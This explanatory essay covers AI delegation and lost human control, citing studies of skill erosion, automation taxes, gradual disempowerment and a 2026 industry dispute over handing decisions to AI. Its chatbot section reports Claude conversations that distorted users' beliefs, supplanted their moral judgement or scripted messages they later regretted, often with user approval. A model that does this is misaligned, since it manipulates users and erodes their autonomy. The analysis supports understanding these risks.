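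From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, which affected whom it investigated. The model took account of whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they weren't told why a score was high. A law requiring a human reviewer therefore wouldn't have been enough to protect the parents.

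Choosing parents at random would have spread the harm more fairly, but the repayments would have been just as ruinous. Under a milder law, the model would still have discriminated, but a family that couldn't document €500 might have lost only €500. The software therefore mattered less here than in Australia, where it produced the false debts itself.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

People also hand decisions to machines of their own accord. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Anthropic, where two of the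 four researchers worked, gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case involving actions, a user might ask a chatbot whether to send a message now, while in a severe case the user lets it make many decisions in different parts of life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

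These rates measure risk rather than harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% (about 270). Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

Severe cases are so rare that rating errors could greatly distort their measured rates. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for false beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases in that category. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. They may also have missed real harm, since they saw each conversation in isolation and many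 people wouldn't return to tell a chatbot that its advice had gone wrong.

To see how users rated such exchanges, the researchers examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's moral judgements or scripts, but this is partly circular, because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The share was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

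A company that trained a chatbot only to please users in the moment might therefore teach it to take over too many of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores responses for use in training, using 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour. Choosing the responses it scored highest had little effect on the behaviour, so the scoring model didn't encourage it but wouldn't correct it either.

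### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society as a whole even without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI abilities. Two of the researchers also worked on the chatbot study.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, and a culture needs people to create it. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%, so the economy is largely people making things for other people.

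If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less, and people will also find it harder to influence them deliberately. A strike puts little pressure on a firm that can run without the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to do what its citizens want. AI may also provide much of the art and companionship through which people now influence one another. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, firms that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

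People might get richer while losing control over decisions that affect them, which would make the loss harder to notice. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford basic necessities.

Oil-rich autocracies fit the argument that people lose influence when the state needs their work less, but plenty of people have influence without doing paid work. Politicians compete for pensioners' votes, although pensioners live among workers. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil revenue, although it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its workers. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a state needs its people somewhat less, but no state has yet been able to manage almost entirely without them.

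Ownership is probably a better objection. An AI system has no money to spend unless somebody gives it some. If people own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds and governments, they can still receive the profits, and businesses will still have a reason to sell them what they want. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people well off, but expect them to have less and less say in how the economy is run. Much depends on whether owners keep effective control. A shareholder who can't follow what her company's AI is doing has only formal control, and people who own no shares depend on the government to tax those who do.

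People could also use AI to resist, for example by scrutinising a budget or organising a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even obedient AI systems won't solve the problem, because competition will push aside firms and governments that insist on slower human decisions. That pressure is real, but laws can restrain it, as they did when many countries banned child labour even though it was profitable.

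Some people object to treating the outcome as settled. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball said people in the industry expect machines to take over from humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't call the outcome inevitable, though it says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Its account of the incentives is convincing, but the step from weaker influence to permanent loss of influence is much more speculative.

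### When delegation gives people more control

Delegating to a machine can also increase a person's control over her life. A blind woman who wants to see a late film may have to ask a friend for a lift. With a driverless taxi, she can decide at the last minute without asking anyone. An ordinary taxi gives her much of this freedom, but its driver might refuse to take her guide dog. The driverless taxi makes driving decisions that she could not have made herself, and she gains control over where she goes and when. The number of decisions a machine makes is therefore a poor measure of how much control people have lost.

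Machines can also help people understand and contest decisions. Someone with a Robodebt notice could now ask a chatbot to explain the calculation and help write an appeal. One of the recruiters had ChatGPT write spreadsheet formulas and explain them, and she can now write some of them herself. Sharma and colleagues don't regard every lost skill as a loss of power, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

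The blind woman does become dependent on the taxi company. If it closes her account or leaves town, she can't drive herself. So a choice of companies and a way to appeal against a ban matter more to her than to a passenger who has a car at home.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, a public dispute arose over how much people should delegate to highly capable AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how common this view was.

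Supporters of the view argue that once evidence shows driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. By the same reasoning, they say, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI control over other decisions that it makes better than people do. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

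The article contrasted these views with statements by two executives at rival companies, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought society might need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI systems and slow some uses so people could adapt to job losses. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing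 their products.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounted that Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit.

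OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman put forward on 30 November, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is still a proposal rather than a change to a product.

Amodei and Altman take similar public positions. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. Comparing two income figures and sending a letter sounds like a task, but in Robodebt that process determined whether hundreds of thousands of people owed the state money.

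The comparison between AI policymaking and driverless cars is also weaker than people who make it suggest. A passenger still chooses where to go, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. People disagree more about how generous benefits should be and who should pay for them. An AI might predict the effects of each policy better than any minister, but people would still have to decide which effects they wanted.

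## Why a firm may knowingly let skills decline

Staff at the loan officer's bank lost control through steps that each made sense, and nobody needed to foresee the result. But a firm that does foresee a loss of skill may still accept it, because the benefits of AI come before the harm from lost skill. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) work out when this choice is profitable and who ends up worse off.

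### A model of skill and output

In their model, someone decides how much of a worker's job to hand to AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The worker's skill, measured by what she produces in a year without AI | Starts at 1 |
| $\bar{S}$ | The most skill she can reach | 1 |
| $u$ | The share of her work handed to AI | To be chosen |
| $\alpha$ | What AI contributes whatever her skill | 1 |
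| $\beta$ | How much AI's contribution depends on her skill | 1 |
| $\gamma$ | How quickly the returns to using more AI diminish | 1 |
| $\kappa$ | How quickly she learns and forgets, per year | 0.3 |
| $\delta$ | How heavily the decision-maker discounts the future, per year | 0.1 |

Her output is

$$(1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)u,$$

where the first part is the work she does alone and the second is the work she does with AI. Her skill changes each year by

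$$\kappa\bar{S}(1-u) - \kappa S.$$

A worker builds skill by practicing without AI and loses it by forgetting. If the share of work she hands to AI, $u$, stays the same, her skill settles at $\bar{S}(1-u)$, so a worker who hands over a quarter of her work eventually loses a quarter of her skill.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, output simplifies to $S + u - u^2$. A decision-maker who ignored the future would hand over half the work, since that maximizes $u - u^2$.

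A decision-maker who looks ahead also counts the lost skill. A unit of skill is worth $1/(\delta+\kappa) = 2.5$, because it adds 1 to output each year but fades at 30% a year, and the decision-maker discounts later output by 10% a year. Using AI reduces skill at a rate of 0.3, so the future loss from a little more AI is $0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.75$ per unit of use. The immediate gain per unit is $1 - 2u$, where $u$ is the share of work handed to AI. The gain equals the loss when $u$ is 0.125, so the best choice is to hand over 12.5% of the work.

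Output immediately rises from 1 to 1.109. Skill then gradually declines towards 0.875, and output falls with it. After almost seven years the worker produces less than she did before she had AI. Her output eventually settles at 0.984, which Caosun and Aral call a steady-state loss.

Adopting AI is still worthwhile at a discount rate of 10%. The present value of all output is 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, because the early gains count for more than the later losses. Warning the decision-maker about skill loss wouldn't prevent it, because she has already taken it into account in cutting AI use from 50% to 12.5%.

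### Who bears the loss

A worker who makes this choice for herself accepts lower output later in return for higher output now. She can't be worse off overall by her own reckoning, because she could have chosen not to use AI.

The case is different if a manager chooses for the worker. Suppose the manager discounts the future at 10% a year, while the worker, who will live with the result for longer, discounts it at 2%.

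| AI use | Value at a 10% discount rate | Value at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| 12.5%, the manager's choice | 10.16 | 49.6 |
| 3.1%, the worker's choice | 10.07 | 50.05 |

The manager's policy leaves the worker worse off than they would have been without AI, an outcome called the augmentation trap. Both foresee the consequences correctly, but the manager gives less weight than the worker does to the years when the worker's skill is gone.

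A worker with a 2% discount rate is unusually patient, and in this example the manager's policy harms only workers who discount at less than about 4.3%. But managers can also be less patient. Caosun and Aral use 33% for a manager who expects to stay three years and 10% for a worker planning ten years ahead. At those rates, the manager would hand over 26% of the work, and the worker would value the result at 9.97, again slightly below 10.

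A worker who is as patient as her manager can also fall into the trap if she values skill outside the job. She may want it for side projects, finding another employer, or the satisfaction of understanding things herself. At a 10% discount rate, the 12.5% policy makes her worse off if skill is worth more to her outside the job than a sixth of what it adds to her output. The firm has no reason to count this outside value. A programmer has more bargaining power in a city with many employers, where she can threaten to leave, than in a company town.

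These losses are small, less than 1% in both examples with different discount rates. The model also measures the worker's welfare by her output, as if her pay followed it. A worker on a fixed salary might not notice the early gain or the later decline until she looked for another job. The calculation also assumes the policy lasts forever. If the worker left after three years and went back to working without AI, she would regain half her lost skill in about 2.3 years.

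### When AI keeps improving

The result depends heavily on AI's own contribution, $\alpha$, which has so far been set to 1. With the other values unchanged, the decision-maker doesn't use AI if $\alpha$ is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25, she adopts it and long-run output falls. Above 1.25, long-run output rises, even though the worker loses more skill.

If $\alpha$ is 2, for example, the best choice is to hand over 62.5% of the work to AI. The worker keeps only 37.5% of her skill, but long-run output is 1.23. When $\alpha$ is 2.75 or more, the best choice is to have AI do all the work.

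The trap can therefore disappear if AI improves soon enough. In the first example, output stays above its original level for almost seven years. If $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 2 in the fifth year, output would never fall below that level, and even the very patient worker would gain.

It also makes sense to practise a skill less if it will soon be worthless. If everybody knows that output will stop depending on the skill in two years, the best level of AI use today rises from 12.5% to 29%. In that case, a fall in skill would not be a sign of a trap.

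But improving AI may also take away the work from which people learn. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff, where AI covers a growing share of tasks. Juniors become experts only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these each year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm can train more experts by having juniors do some of the remaining work unaided, but they do it less well at first.

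These dates are very uncertain because they depend on how quickly AI picks up experts' unwritten knowledge, for which Catrinescu has no measured rate. In the model, new work that AI can't yet do also keeps appearing. If AI learned to do such work almost as soon as it appeared, a shortage of experts would matter much less.

### Why novices and experts may diverge

The same tool can have opposite effects on two workers. When $\beta$ is below 1, AI partly makes up for a lack of skill, so novices gain more from it than experts do. Novices then use it more, practise less, and become more dependent on it. Experts gain little from it and keep practising. When $\beta$ is 1 or more, workers with the same potential all end up with the same skill, whatever skill they started with.

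In Caosun and Aral's example, workers can reach a skill level of 5. Those who start above about 1.67 get there, while those who start below it lose all their skill. A less patient manager raises this threshold, so a worker who starts just above 1.67 could become an expert if she chose her own AI use but lose all her skill under the manager's policy.

However, the threshold of 1.67 is correct only for a decision-maker who ignores the future value of skill. In this illustration, $\alpha$ is 2.5, $\beta$ is 0.3, and $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. A complete beginner who handed everything to AI would produce 1.5 a year, worth 15 in total. If she practised without AI, her output would be worth 25, so a decision-maker who looked ahead would let her practise.

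With better AI, the outcomes for beginners and experts could still diverge. If $\alpha$ were 4, a beginner's output would be worth 30 with full automation, more than the 25 from practising alone. An expert's would be worth 37.5 with full automation and 50 without AI. A foresighted firm might therefore still give up on its novices, but only with a more capable AI than the one in the illustration.

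### Keeping workers as a fallback

In Caosun and Aral's model, AI never breaks down, so a firm has no need to keep anyone ready to take over. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) adds this need and separates progress in capability (how good AI's output is when it works) from progress in reliability (how often it works). Workers in this model perform worse than a functioning AI, so involving them reduces output now but builds skill for when the AI fails.

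If workers can't change employer, the firm gives them less practice when it expects AI to become more reliable, because their skills are worth less if it rarely needs them. A rise in AI's future capability doesn't change how much practice they get, because even a more capable AI can't help during an outage. The firm concentrates practice on its least skilled workers, who improve most and whose wages rise least as they improve. It stops giving them practice once they are good enough to serve as a fallback.

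As Bainbridge argued, a more reliable AI also makes skill harder to keep, because workers get less practice at handling failures. With the learning and forgetting rates that Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations, the firm must keep workers 57% engaged to preserve their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% engaged if it fails 5% of the time. The firm would have to give up more output to preserve a skill that it needs less often.

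Competition for workers can change whom a firm trains. If every employer pays the same wage for a given level of skill, a firm can attract people by offering practice that will raise their future pay. This appeals most to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, so practice may shift from the least skilled to the most skilled of the workers below the AI's level. But if workers give little weight to training when they choose a job, the firm trains them less than it would if they couldn't leave, because a rival may get the benefit.

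In this model, a failure costs the firm only the output it loses. That assumption may be about right when the failure is a late report. But if a driverless taxi company's remote staff give bad guidance to a car that needs help, a pedestrian may be hurt, and the company would keep too little skill in reserve unless it had to pay for the harm.

### When better AI lowers output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that people can also produce less with a better AI even if they have lost no skill. This can happen when they have to decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI will succeed.

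Suppose a finished task is worth 1, and the effort of doing it properly reduces that value by 0.2 for the worker. She gains 0.8 if she does it herself. If she leaves it to an AI that succeeds with probability $q$, she gains $q$ on average. So she does the work herself, and always finishes it, as long as the AI succeeds less than 80% of the time. If the AI improves to 81%, she leaves the task to the AI, and average output falls from 1 to 0.81. Output returns to 1 only when the AI is perfect.

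The worker is slightly better off, since she gains 0.81 instead of 0.8. The loss falls on whoever needed the task done. This resembles the driver who looks up less often as her car improves, except that here the inattention is deliberate. The effect disappears if the worker can see that the AI has failed and still has time to do the job.

The effect depends on how the returns to extra work diminish. Aouad and colleagues find that for some kinds of work, a more proficient AI always raises output.

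They also study skill loss separately, with an AI that never fails. As the AI gets better, long-run output can rise, then fall, then rise again. It falls when people put in less effort and the resulting loss of skill outweighs what the AI adds, and it recovers once the AI is good enough to make up for the lost skill. The fall happens only if people forget quickly, so it is more likely for a newly learned programming tool than for basic arithmetic.

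### Why people may not go back

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker can stop using AI and recover her skill if using it turns out to be a mistake. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes how a whole population could fail to do so.

Each person in this model works either with AI or without it. Those who work without it earn an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Everyone who works with AI earns the same amount, $b$. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else, and are more likely to copy a person who earns more.

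A population of experts adopts AI only when $b$ is above 1, because otherwise the first users earn less than their colleagues. With Lambiotte's standard values, the population returns to unaided work only if $b$ falls below 0.32. If nobody lost skill, people would return as soon as $b$ fell below 1. But the first person to go back has almost no skill left, so she earns little and others see no reason to copy her. She may give up before she has relearned much.

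A temporary price cut can therefore have a lasting effect. In one set of simulations, people occasionally switch at random between working with and without AI, which moves the two thresholds to about 0.82 and 0.48. Working with AI earns 0.6 at first, and few people do it. A price cut then temporarily raises these earnings to 1.2. When people reconsidered their choice about once a week, a 15-week cut had no lasting effect in any of 20 simulated populations. After a 16-week cut, 30% of the populations stayed with AI when the old price returned, and after a 17-week cut all of them did. Most people in the populations that stayed then earned 0.6, although a practised person could earn nearly 1 without AI.

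The simulated people in Lambiotte's model are very shortsighted, however. At the simulated rate of learning, someone with no skill would overtake the AI after about five weeks of unaided practice. A person who knew this would accept five weeks of worse results, and a firm could pay its staff to do so. The model is more convincing for skills that take years to relearn, or for people who can't afford a temporary drop in income.

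Unlike Caosun and Aral's model, Lambiotte's lets people learn and forget at different speeds. How fast people relearn determines whether the population can go back. Doubling that speed raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so retraining could make a real difference. How fast people forget doesn't change the threshold, but it affects how easily they get stuck. At the slowest rate of forgetting Lambiotte tried, a price cut had to continue for about 37 weeks to have a lasting effect, compared with 11 weeks at the fastest.

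### How realistic the assumptions are

Caosun and Aral's results depend on several simplifications besides the assumption that AI quality stays fixed. The most important may be that skill falls in proportion to AI use. Somebody who drives 35 hours a week instead of 40 probably drives just as well. If modest practice is enough to keep a skill, workers who hand 12.5% of their work to AI lose no skill, and the loss in the worked example disappears. Caosun and Aral show that a long-run loss doesn't require their exact formulas, but it does require that even a little AI use reduces output through lost skill by more than it adds.

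The results also depend on the model's single rate for learning and forgetting, $\kappa$. If both are slower, with $\kappa$ at 0.1, the best use of AI doubles to 25%, because the benefits of practice take longer to arrive. Long-run output then falls to 0.94 instead of 0.984. A foresighted firm is therefore most willing to lose skills that take a decade to build. Recovery would take longer than in the model if people relearn more slowly than they forget, but someone who once knew a skill may relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it.

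The model has only one skill, and using AI can only reduce it. But a programmer who stops writing routine code may get better at designing systems or checking the AI's work. The experiments in which students and customer-service staff learned from AI contradict the assumption too. In the worked example, new abilities that raised output by just 1.6% of its original level would cancel the long-run loss. However, a single measure of skill could also hide a loss, if a worker became more productive overall but forgot the one thing she needed to know in an emergency.

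### Which predictions have been tested

Caosun and Aral checked one part of their model against experiments on AI at work. They ranked occupations by how much judgement the work requires, as a rough measure of $\beta$. Among seven experiments with enough data, this ranking separated the three in which weaker workers gained most from the two in which stronger workers gained most. This supports the idea that AI rewards skill in some jobs and replaces it in others, but the sample is tiny, and the check doesn't show whether anyone's skill declined.

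The model also predicts that experienced workers will use AI more where it rewards their judgement and less where it replaces that judgement. Catrinescu cites a 2026 study of software developers that is consistent with this prediction. More experienced developers accepted more suggestions from coding agents, which need direction, but fewer from autocomplete.

Evidence on the prediction that people get worse at working without AI is mixed, as the colonoscopy and customer-service studies showed.

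The most important prediction for the trap is that impatient managers cause more skill loss. Caosun and Aral suggest testing it by paying some managers bonuses for short-term results and others for results over several years, then comparing how much AI the two groups use and how well their workers perform without it. They haven't run this experiment, and Lambiotte hasn't fitted the model of irreversible adoption to data either. Both models show how a lasting loss could happen, but they are weak evidence about how often it does.

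## Why markets may automate more than society would choose

A firm that lets its workers' skills decline bears part of the loss, because those workers produce less later. Automation can also harm people outside the firm. Economists call these harms externalities, and a firm that considers only its own profits has no reason to count them. Displaced workers may run short of money while they retrain, other firms may lose customers, and people who rely on AI may stop adding to knowledge that everyone uses. Taxes can also encourage too much automation by making workers look more expensive relative to machines than they really are.

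### So-so automation

These problems are worst for machines that replace workers but barely raise productivity, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. EIG's *AI*, an essay on whether governments should steer the technology, gives the usual example of self-checkout. Customers do the scanning that cashiers once did, so the shop saves some wages, but not enough to expand or hire people for other work. A machine that is far better than a worker saves more money, and spending that money creates jobs elsewhere.

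Some so-so automation is almost inevitable, because a firm keeps buying machines until the last one saves it almost nothing. Keeping a worker instead of that last machine would hardly reduce society's output, but the worker loses a lot when replaced if jobs are scarce. So even a slight bias towards machines can harm workers more than it saves in costs.

### Taxes on workers and machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that American taxes favour automation over labour. They estimate that taxes took about 25.5% of what employers paid for labour in the 2010s, but only about 10% of the return on equipment and software. The rate on equipment and software had been about 20% in 2000, and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

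Suppose a woman would do a job for no less than $30,000 a year after tax. A machine that could do the same job loses $28,000 of its value each year through wear, and the people who finance it want a return of $10,000 a year after tax. Taxes fall on all of her pay but only on the machine's return.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before any tax | $30,000 | $38,000 |
| Cost to the firm at the 2010s rates | $40,268 | $39,111 |
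| Cost to the firm at the rates Acemoglu and colleagues recommend | $36,684 | $41,633 |

At the 2010s rates, the firm saves about $1,200 a year by replacing her. But the government loses about $9,200 in tax, so society as a whole is $8,000 worse off.

The recommended tax rates are 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital. The usual advice is to tax something lightly if people would supply much less of it when taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that workers and savers respond to taxes about equally, but that the labour market already provides too few jobs, which is a reason to tax labour less. In their model, moving to these rates would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption, because people who take the extra jobs earn more but give up time they valued.

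If the government couldn't change its other taxes, a tax on automation would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10%. This is different from taxing all machines. In the model, the best policy combines an automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital, because society benefits from using plenty of machines for the work they do far better than people.

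#### How strong is the evidence?

The recommended rates depend heavily on how savers respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that if savers keep 1% more of their return, they supply 0.65% more capital. In comments published with the paper, Eric Zwick cited another study that put the response at 6% to 14%. Robert Hall, another economist in the discussion, suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%. That is roughly the rate the United States charged in the 2010s, although its taxes on labour could still have been too high. Restrepo replied that the gains in employment and welfare remain when savers respond more strongly.

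There is also little direct evidence that these taxes caused much automation. Zwick cites studies in which employment stayed the same or rose in places and firms that benefited from faster tax deductions for equipment. In another study he cites, firms that bought more equipment because of the deductions employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. That result fits the theory better, but it suggests that the harm falls on some workers rather than on employment as a whole.

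#### Changes in the law

More generous depreciation allowances accounted for about half of the fall in the tax on equipment and software before 2017. A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years, but "bonus depreciation" lets it deduct some or all of the cost immediately. The 2017 reform raised the bonus to 100% for 2018 to 2022, before it fell to 40% by 2025. A new tax act restored the full deduction in July 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) explains. Brownstein's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) reports that the act made the deduction permanent. The low tax on machines that followed the 2017 reform has therefore probably returned for good, unless Congress changes the law.

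Zwick doubts that bonus depreciation matters much, because it changes when a firm deducts the cost of a machine but not how much it deducts. Suppose a firm pays tax at 21% and buys a machine for $100,000. If it deducts the whole cost now, it saves $21,000 in tax. If it deducts the cost in five equal yearly parts, starting now, the savings are worth about $19,800 today at an interest rate of 3%, or $18,100 at 8%. Deducting the whole cost now is therefore equivalent to a discount of about 1% to 3% on the machine. A discount that small won't persuade a firm to automate a job that people do much more cheaply, but it could when the machine and the workers cost about the same.

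#### The Tax Foundation's objections

In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, a Tax Foundation article, Watson disputes both the harm from automation and the tilt toward it. He cites a study of 17 countries in which robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, though it found some signs of harm to low-skilled workers. He also notes that cash machines reduced the number of tellers at each bank branch, but banks then opened more branches. This is good evidence that automation is often beneficial, but weaker evidence that the last few machines firms buy are worth having, since the average robot can be very useful even if the marginal one isn't.

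Watson also cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that overall taxes on labour were only slightly higher than those on capital in 2018. But a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine cares about the tax on that machine, not the average tax on all capital. Watson himself says that with full deduction, the marginal tax on an investment that only just breaks even falls to zero.

His best argument is that firms can already deduct wages immediately, so letting them deduct the cost of machines immediately treats the two alike. This is true of the tax on the firm's profits. But the worker also owes income and payroll taxes on her wages, while the owners of a machine that only just pays for itself owe little or nothing, so the tax system as a whole still doesn't treat labor and machines equally.

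Hemel (2019), in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, asks whether a robot is really capital or a form of stored labour. The people who design and build machines also pay tax on their wages. In the example above, if the machine's entire price consisted of wages taxed at 25.5%, its cost before tax would be about $28,300 a year rather than $38,000, and replacing the worker would make sense. If wages made up less than about four-fifths of the price, the tax tilt would still cause waste. Comparing tax rates on labour and capital therefore probably exaggerates the tilt, though accounting for the tax on those wages may not remove it.

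### Workers who cannot borrow while they retrain

Even with neutral taxes, automation may happen too fast. When a machine takes over someone's occupation, her income falls, then partly recovers once she has retrained and found other work. She could spread the loss over many years by borrowing against her future pay, but banks rarely lend to people without a job, so she may have to cut her spending sharply while her income is lowest.

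*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms automate too much in these conditions. A firm uses the market interest rate to weigh income this year against income in ten years. A displaced worker who is struggling to pay her rent puts far more weight on this year's income than the firm does. Suppose that delaying a machine gives her an extra $5,000 now but costs other people $6,000. The delay may still be worthwhile, because if she is living on half her usual income, $5,000 may matter as much to her as $10,000 normally would.

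In the model, the best policy is a temporary tax on automation. When the model is calibrated to the American economy, the tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It delays the point at which half of the eventual automation is complete from year 16 to year 22. The tax is worthwhile in the model even if the government doesn't care about equality.

| Group | Change in welfare, measured as consumption |
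|---|---|
| Workers whose occupation firms automate | +0.80% |
| Other existing workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society overall | +0.20% |

The overall gain is small, and its size is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated it at 4%, twenty times the later figure. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

The government would not need to delay useful machines if it could give or lend displaced workers enough money. Beraja and Zorzi accept this, but estimate that matching the benefit of their automation tax would take about $20,000 per displaced worker, far more in total than the United States spends on its existing programme for workers displaced by trade. Direct help is therefore expensive for the government, though not necessarily for society, since the tax also makes other people pay, but less visibly.

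The history of telephone operators supports the idea that the transition is the main problem. EIG recounts research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on AT&T's mechanical switches, which replaced one of the most common jobs for American women. Years later, many displaced operators were out of work or in worse-paid jobs, but later groups of young women found other work without a lasting loss. A permanent tax on the switches would have kept later generations from the benefits in order to protect people who had already retired.

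Some models don't support a permanent robot tax either. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) compares long-run outcomes and finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. This is consistent with Beraja and Zorzi's result, because their tax also disappears in the long run.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off may reduce other firms' sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* presents a model in which every firm foresees this loss of sales but still automates.

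Ten identical firms could each save 10 by automating, but the workers each firm laid off would then spend 30 less, and this loss would fall equally on all ten firms. If only one firm automated, it would save 10 and lose 3, leaving it 7 better off, while the other nine would lose 3 each.

| Firms that automate | Result for each firm that automates | Result for each firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
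| 1 | +7 | −3 |
| 3 | +1 | −9 |
| 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 9 | −17 | −27 |
| 10 | −20 | None left |

Automating leaves a firm 7 better off than holding back, whatever the others do. If the other nine have automated, the last firm loses 27 if it holds back and 20 if it automates. So all ten automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last without enforcement, since each firm would gain 7 by breaking it.

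In general, let $s$ be what a firm saves by automating a task, $\ell$ the spending that disappears, and $N$ the number of firms. A firm automates if

$$s > \frac{\ell}{N},$$

but the firms as a group gain only if $s > \ell$. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 30 and wouldn't automate. With two firms, each would bear 15, which is still more than the saving. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears less of the harm it causes.

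A tax of 27 on each firm that automates would solve the problem, since it equals the loss the firm imposes on the other nine. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that a universal basic income wouldn't change a firm's decision to automate, because the firm would receive the extra spending either way. A tax on profits wouldn't change it either, because the choice that earns the most before tax still earns the most after tax.

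#### What the result assumes

The lost spending depends on three things:

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w,$$

where $w$ is the wage, $\lambda$ is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products, and $\eta$ is the share of lost income that they recover through new jobs or benefits. The figures in the example would fit a wage of 60, half of it spent on the firms' products, and an AI system that costs 50. They also require that displaced workers recover none of their lost income.

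If the workers recovered two-thirds of their lost income, the lost spending would fall from 30 to 10, and the firms would break even. If they found better-paid work, $\eta$ would exceed 1, spending would rise, and firms could automate too little, because each would receive only a tenth of the benefit. Past studies found large and lasting losses for displaced workers, so full recovery looks optimistic, though assuming no recovery at all seems too pessimistic.

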